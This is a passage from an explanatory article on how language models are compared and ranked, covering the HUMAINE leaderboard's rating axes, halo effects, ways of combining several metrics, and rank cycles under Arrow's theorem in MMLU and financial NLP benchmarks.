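### Differences between axes and age groups

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model. Other models' ranks depended more on the quality being rated. Grok 3 was second on task performance but eighth on both style and adaptiveness. Mistral's Magistral Medium was second on adaptiveness, seventh on task performance and twelfth on trust. Petrova and colleagues' results put Gemini first for every quality, but in their discussion they say that DeepSeek V3 leads on style.

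Age made the most difference to the rankings. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Magistral ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 or over. Among Britons, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

Some of these shifts are probably due to chance. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or about 130 to 190 per model, so a model's win rate within a group could easily be off by four percentage points. Many lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart, and an error of that size could move them several places. But the groups are roughly similar in size, so chance alone should not make the shifts for age about twice as large as the others, and a real difference between age groups is likely.

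Trust ratings hardly separated the models, since participants called a tie 65% of the time, compared with 10% for the overall winner. Ties on task performance ranged from 32% among the youngest participants to 39% among the oldest, and ties on style from 17% to 20%. Prolific suggests that the leading models may have become similarly safe, or that the trust question often didn't apply. The second explanation is plausible because people chose their own topics, and 71.5% of the conversations were requests for information. A chat about football gives little reason to trust one model more than the other. Comparing models on honesty would require questions likely to elicit misleading answers.

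### Do people judge the qualities separately?

People who like something overall tend to rate it highly even on qualities they have barely considered. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named this the halo effect in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence and character agreed too closely to be believable. Someone who enjoyed a conversation with a model may call it trustworthy without checking its facts. Ratings on four axes would then mostly reflect one overall opinion.

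Prolific's pilot study gives some reason to worry about this. In it, 514 Americans did six everyday tasks, such as planning meals, using a different model for each, and rated the models on 30 qualities. Petrova and colleagues then used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying qualities that could explain why ratings rise and fall together. They started with five underlying qualities, but the estimated correlation between two of them, task effectiveness and reasoning, was 1.006. A real correlation can't exceed 1, so the researchers couldn't use the ratings to distinguish the two.

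They settled on four axes and report high consistency among the ratings within each one, with scores from 0.89 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. A strong halo effect would also produce such scores, because they show only that ratings within an axis are correlated, not that the axes differ. The pilot participants hardly distinguished adaptiveness from task effectiveness and reasoning, but adaptiveness is still a separate axis on the leaderboard. Trust was more distinct, though it too was correlated with general performance.

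Participants in the main study seem to have made some distinctions between qualities. They chose a tie 65% of the time on trust but 10% of the time on the overall question, which would not have happened if they had copied their overall choice to every axis. The halo effect could still have influenced them when they did pick one model as more trustworthy.

A high correlation doesn't prove a halo effect either, because a better model may really be both more helpful and more honest. One could test for a halo effect by having different people rate each axis. If helpfulness and trust were much less correlated when the ratings came from different people, a halo effect would be a likely reason. In HUMAINE, the same person rates every axis, so its standard design can't test for this.

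It may be better to measure accuracy by checking the answers than by asking people about them. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, used two language models to check pairs of answers to mathematics questions on Arena, and kept the 2,143 pairs on which the models agreed. In 23% of the pairs only one answer was correct, and users picked it 74% of the time. In 67% both were correct, but users still chose a winner in 56% of those. Overall preference is therefore related to accuracy but is a poor substitute for it. Asking users a separate question about accuracy might not help much, because a user who overlooks an error when choosing the better answer would probably overlook it when judging accuracy too.

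### Choosing one model from several ratings

Separate ratings don't say which model to use. Suppose three models have these scores out of ten:

| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 9 |

A beats B on helpfulness and style, B beats C on helpfulness and honesty, and C beats A on honesty and style. Anyone who prefers whichever model wins on more qualities, as May thought his students did, will therefore again prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

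Fixed weights remove the cycle by giving each model one total:

| Weights for helpfulness, honesty and style | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 7.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 7.0 | 7.4 | 6.6 |

Both sets of weights seem reasonable, but A wins with one and B with the other. Moving ten percentage points of weight from helpfulness to honesty changes the winner, and we can't determine from the scores which weights are right.

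The effect of a weight also depends on how its axis is scaled. HUMAINE's published score counts a win as one point and a tie as half. A model that would win 73% of decisive votes against a rival can expect 71% of the points on the overall question, where evenly matched models tie 10% of the time. On trust, where evenly matched models tie 65% of the time, it can expect only 59%. Averaging the published scores with equal weights would therefore give trust much less influence than an axis with few ties.

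### Shortlists, minimum scores and personal weights

One way to avoid weights is to list every model that no other model beats on all axes. The list leaves out only models that nobody should choose, as long as the axes cover everything that matters. In the example, it leaves out none. If the four HUMAINE axes were unrelated, about 14 of the 28 models would remain on average. Because the axes are related, the list is probably much shorter. If Gemini really is first on all four, it is the only model left, but if DeepSeek leads on style, at least two remain.

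A buyer could also set a minimum score on one axis and choose the best remaining model on another. If the minimum for honesty is 6, A drops out and B is the most helpful model left, but if the minimum is 5, A wins. This suits qualities where points above the minimum matter little, but a tiny difference in score near the minimum can change which model is chosen.

Ratings from pairwise comparisons are a bad basis for such minimums because they only measure models relative to each other. HUMAINE sets the average score on each axis to zero. Adding several dishonest models would therefore raise every other model's honesty score, so a model could pass the minimum without becoming more honest. A minimum makes more sense for something measured directly, such as the share of factual questions a model answers correctly.

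A third approach lets users choose the weights. Dynaboard, a 2021 evaluation platform, let users weight measures such as accuracy, robustness and efficiency. Jung and colleagues built a similar tool for Arena votes that weights topics instead. They sorted 135,634 votes on 53 models into eight broad areas, 53 categories and 400 narrower topics. A user picks the relevant ones, can give some of them double weight, and sees the models ranked by their win rates.

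A model's rank can depend heavily on the choice of topics. About 30% of the prompts were about software development and AI, so these topics dominate the overall ranking. No Claude model was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model, ranked 19th overall and first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses. Luck is very unlikely to explain a record this lopsided, even though Jung and colleagues compared many models across 53 categories and some would stand out by chance.

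In 45-minute sessions, ten people who had developed or evaluated AI models each used the tool to choose one of ten models for a particular job, such as tutoring. They often looked at sample prompts and dropped irrelevant topics, and one ignored a model's 100% win rate because it came from too few votes. The sessions show that people can use such a tool sensibly, but there was no comparison group to test whether it leads them to better choices. Jung and colleagues also warn that users may choose weights that reflect narrow goals or their organization's biases. The tool ranks models only by preference votes, so giving mathematics more weight still rewards answers that users wrongly believed were correct.

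### Arrow's theorem with metrics as voters

Combining the rankings without choosing weights has its own limits. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats each metric, such as accuracy or speed, as a voter that ranks the models, so Arrow's theorem applies. With at least three models and two metrics, any rule that always produces a ranking without cycles must do at least one of three things: sometimes let a third model affect the order of two others, sometimes override unanimous metrics, or always follow one metric.

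Preferring the model that wins on more metrics avoids that dependence but can produce a cycle. Averaging each model's ranks prevents cycles, but adding a third model can change the order of two others. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 language models by their average rank on accuracy, speed and brevity in a high school history test. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, faster than Claude and slower than GPT-3.5. Claude fell to fifth place, below GPT-3.5, although neither model's results had changed. Adding one model reversed the order of at least two others in 44 of the 57 subjects they examined.

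The theorem covers only rules that use rankings and ignore the size of differences. A weighted total can avoid both problems because it uses the scores themselves, but someone has to decide how many seconds of waiting a percentage point of accuracy is worth.

### Cycles in 51 of 57 subjects

The 57 subjects belong to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Gordienko and colleagues used results from HELM, a set of evaluations that also records how long each model took and how much it wrote. In formal logic, three models formed a cycle:

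| Model | Accuracy | Time | Output length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65% | 0.49 seconds | 1.17 bytes |
| Qwen1.5 | 49% | 0.32 seconds | 2.00 bytes |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 0.41 seconds | 1.00 byte |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. The last result is hard to accept as a preference, because GPT-3.5 wins by only 0.08 seconds and less than a fifth of a byte, while its accuracy is 25 percentage points lower. Counting how many metrics each model wins gives each of these tiny advantages as much weight as the large difference in accuracy.

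Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects, but they counted a subject if any three of the 22 models formed a cycle on any three of six metrics. The metrics included accuracy, running time and several measures of length and probability. This gives about 30,000 combinations per subject, so finding a cycle in most subjects doesn't mean that cycles are the usual result.

Their other tests give a better idea of how common cycles are. They chose 83 sets of three to nine models and compared them in every subject on accuracy, time and length. The majority of metrics gave a consistent ranking in 3,825 of the 4,731 cases (81%). In 84% of cases, one model beat every other, which is enough for someone who needs only one model.

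The result depends heavily on the metrics:

| Metrics | Cases with a consistent ranking |
|---|---|
| Three measures of accuracy | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, one of time or length | 99.9% |
| One of accuracy, plus time and length | 80.8% |

The accuracy measures differ only in how strictly they check the format of an answer, so two of them will nearly always agree and outvote the third metric. The ranking becomes consistent because accuracy counts twice, much as copies of a task can determine an average. A consistent ranking therefore doesn't prove that the metrics are weighted sensibly.

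### When a majority of metrics can't cycle

With an odd number of metrics and no ties, three models can't form a cycle if one of them is never last or never in the middle. Suppose A beats B on most metrics, B beats C on most, and C beats A on most. Any two majorities share at least one metric, so some metric ranks the models A, B, C. For the same reason, another ranks them B, C, A, and another C, A, B. Each model is therefore last on one of these metrics and in the middle on another.

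Gordienko and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to test benchmarks for three patterns:

- **Single-peaked rankings:** the models fit on a line so that each metric has a favourite and ranks models lower the further they are from it on either side. Of any three models, the one in the middle of the line is never last.
- **Group-separable rankings:** any set of models splits into two groups, and each metric puts one whole group above the other. Of any three models, one is never in the middle.
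- **Nearly identical rankings:** any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

These patterns can hold even when the metrics have different winners. In the human ageing subject, a later version of GPT-4 was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and an earlier version of GPT-4 wrote the shortest answers. The three can be placed in order along a line with the earlier GPT-4 in the middle, and it beats each of the others on two of the three metrics.

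Of the 4,731 cases that used accuracy, time and length, 3,081 had at least one of the patterns and 3,825 had a consistent ranking. The patterns are therefore sufficient for a consistent ranking but not necessary. They were much rarer when Gordienko and colleagues compared seven machine-learning methods on accuracy, training time and prediction time. Four of the 80 datasets had one of the patterns, but 40 had a consistent ranking and another 21 had a model that beat all the others.

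If no model beats all the others, Gordienko and colleagues suggest a shortlist: the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. This narrowed the choice on 18 of the remaining 19 datasets. They suggest choosing from the shortlist by whatever matters most to the user, such as accuracy. The user still has to judge what matters most, but only among models that the majority of metrics don't separate.

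A consistent ranking can also change with the choice of questions. When Gordienko and colleagues redrew the exam questions at random from the original set, the winner on accuracy, time and length stayed the same in 87% of samples on average, but the full ranking stayed the same in only 76%.

### A financial test without cycles

In *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found no cycles among four language models. The models read 253 exchanges between investors and Japanese companies and classified each company's reply on a five-point scale from strong refusal to strong commitment. The researchers varied the instructions and the randomness of the models' answers, then scored the results with three metrics, which gave 45 rankings. They treated each ranking as a vote. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat each of the other models in a majority of the rankings, followed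 by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.

This doesn't contradict the cycles in MMLU. All three metrics measure how well a model's labels match the correct ones, and none measures speed or length. Gordienko and colleagues also found no cycles when they used only accuracy measures. The absence of cycles is also weak evidence of any pattern, because with just four models, 45 random rankings would produce no cycles at least 65% of the time.

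The order of the models is also uncertain. Under the main instructions, Claude was correct on 61.7% of the exchanges and Qwen on 54.2%, but no two models differed significantly in accuracy after a correction for testing six pairs.

Chang and colleagues had also excluded two metrics before ranking the models. One gave credit for near misses, so always choosing the most common label scored 91%. The other used a model's accuracy on its worst category, and the rarest category had only two examples. With these metrics included, a Bradley–Terry fit ranked Qwen above Gemini, while the Borda count kept Gemini ahead. The choice of metrics therefore affected the ranking even without a cycle.
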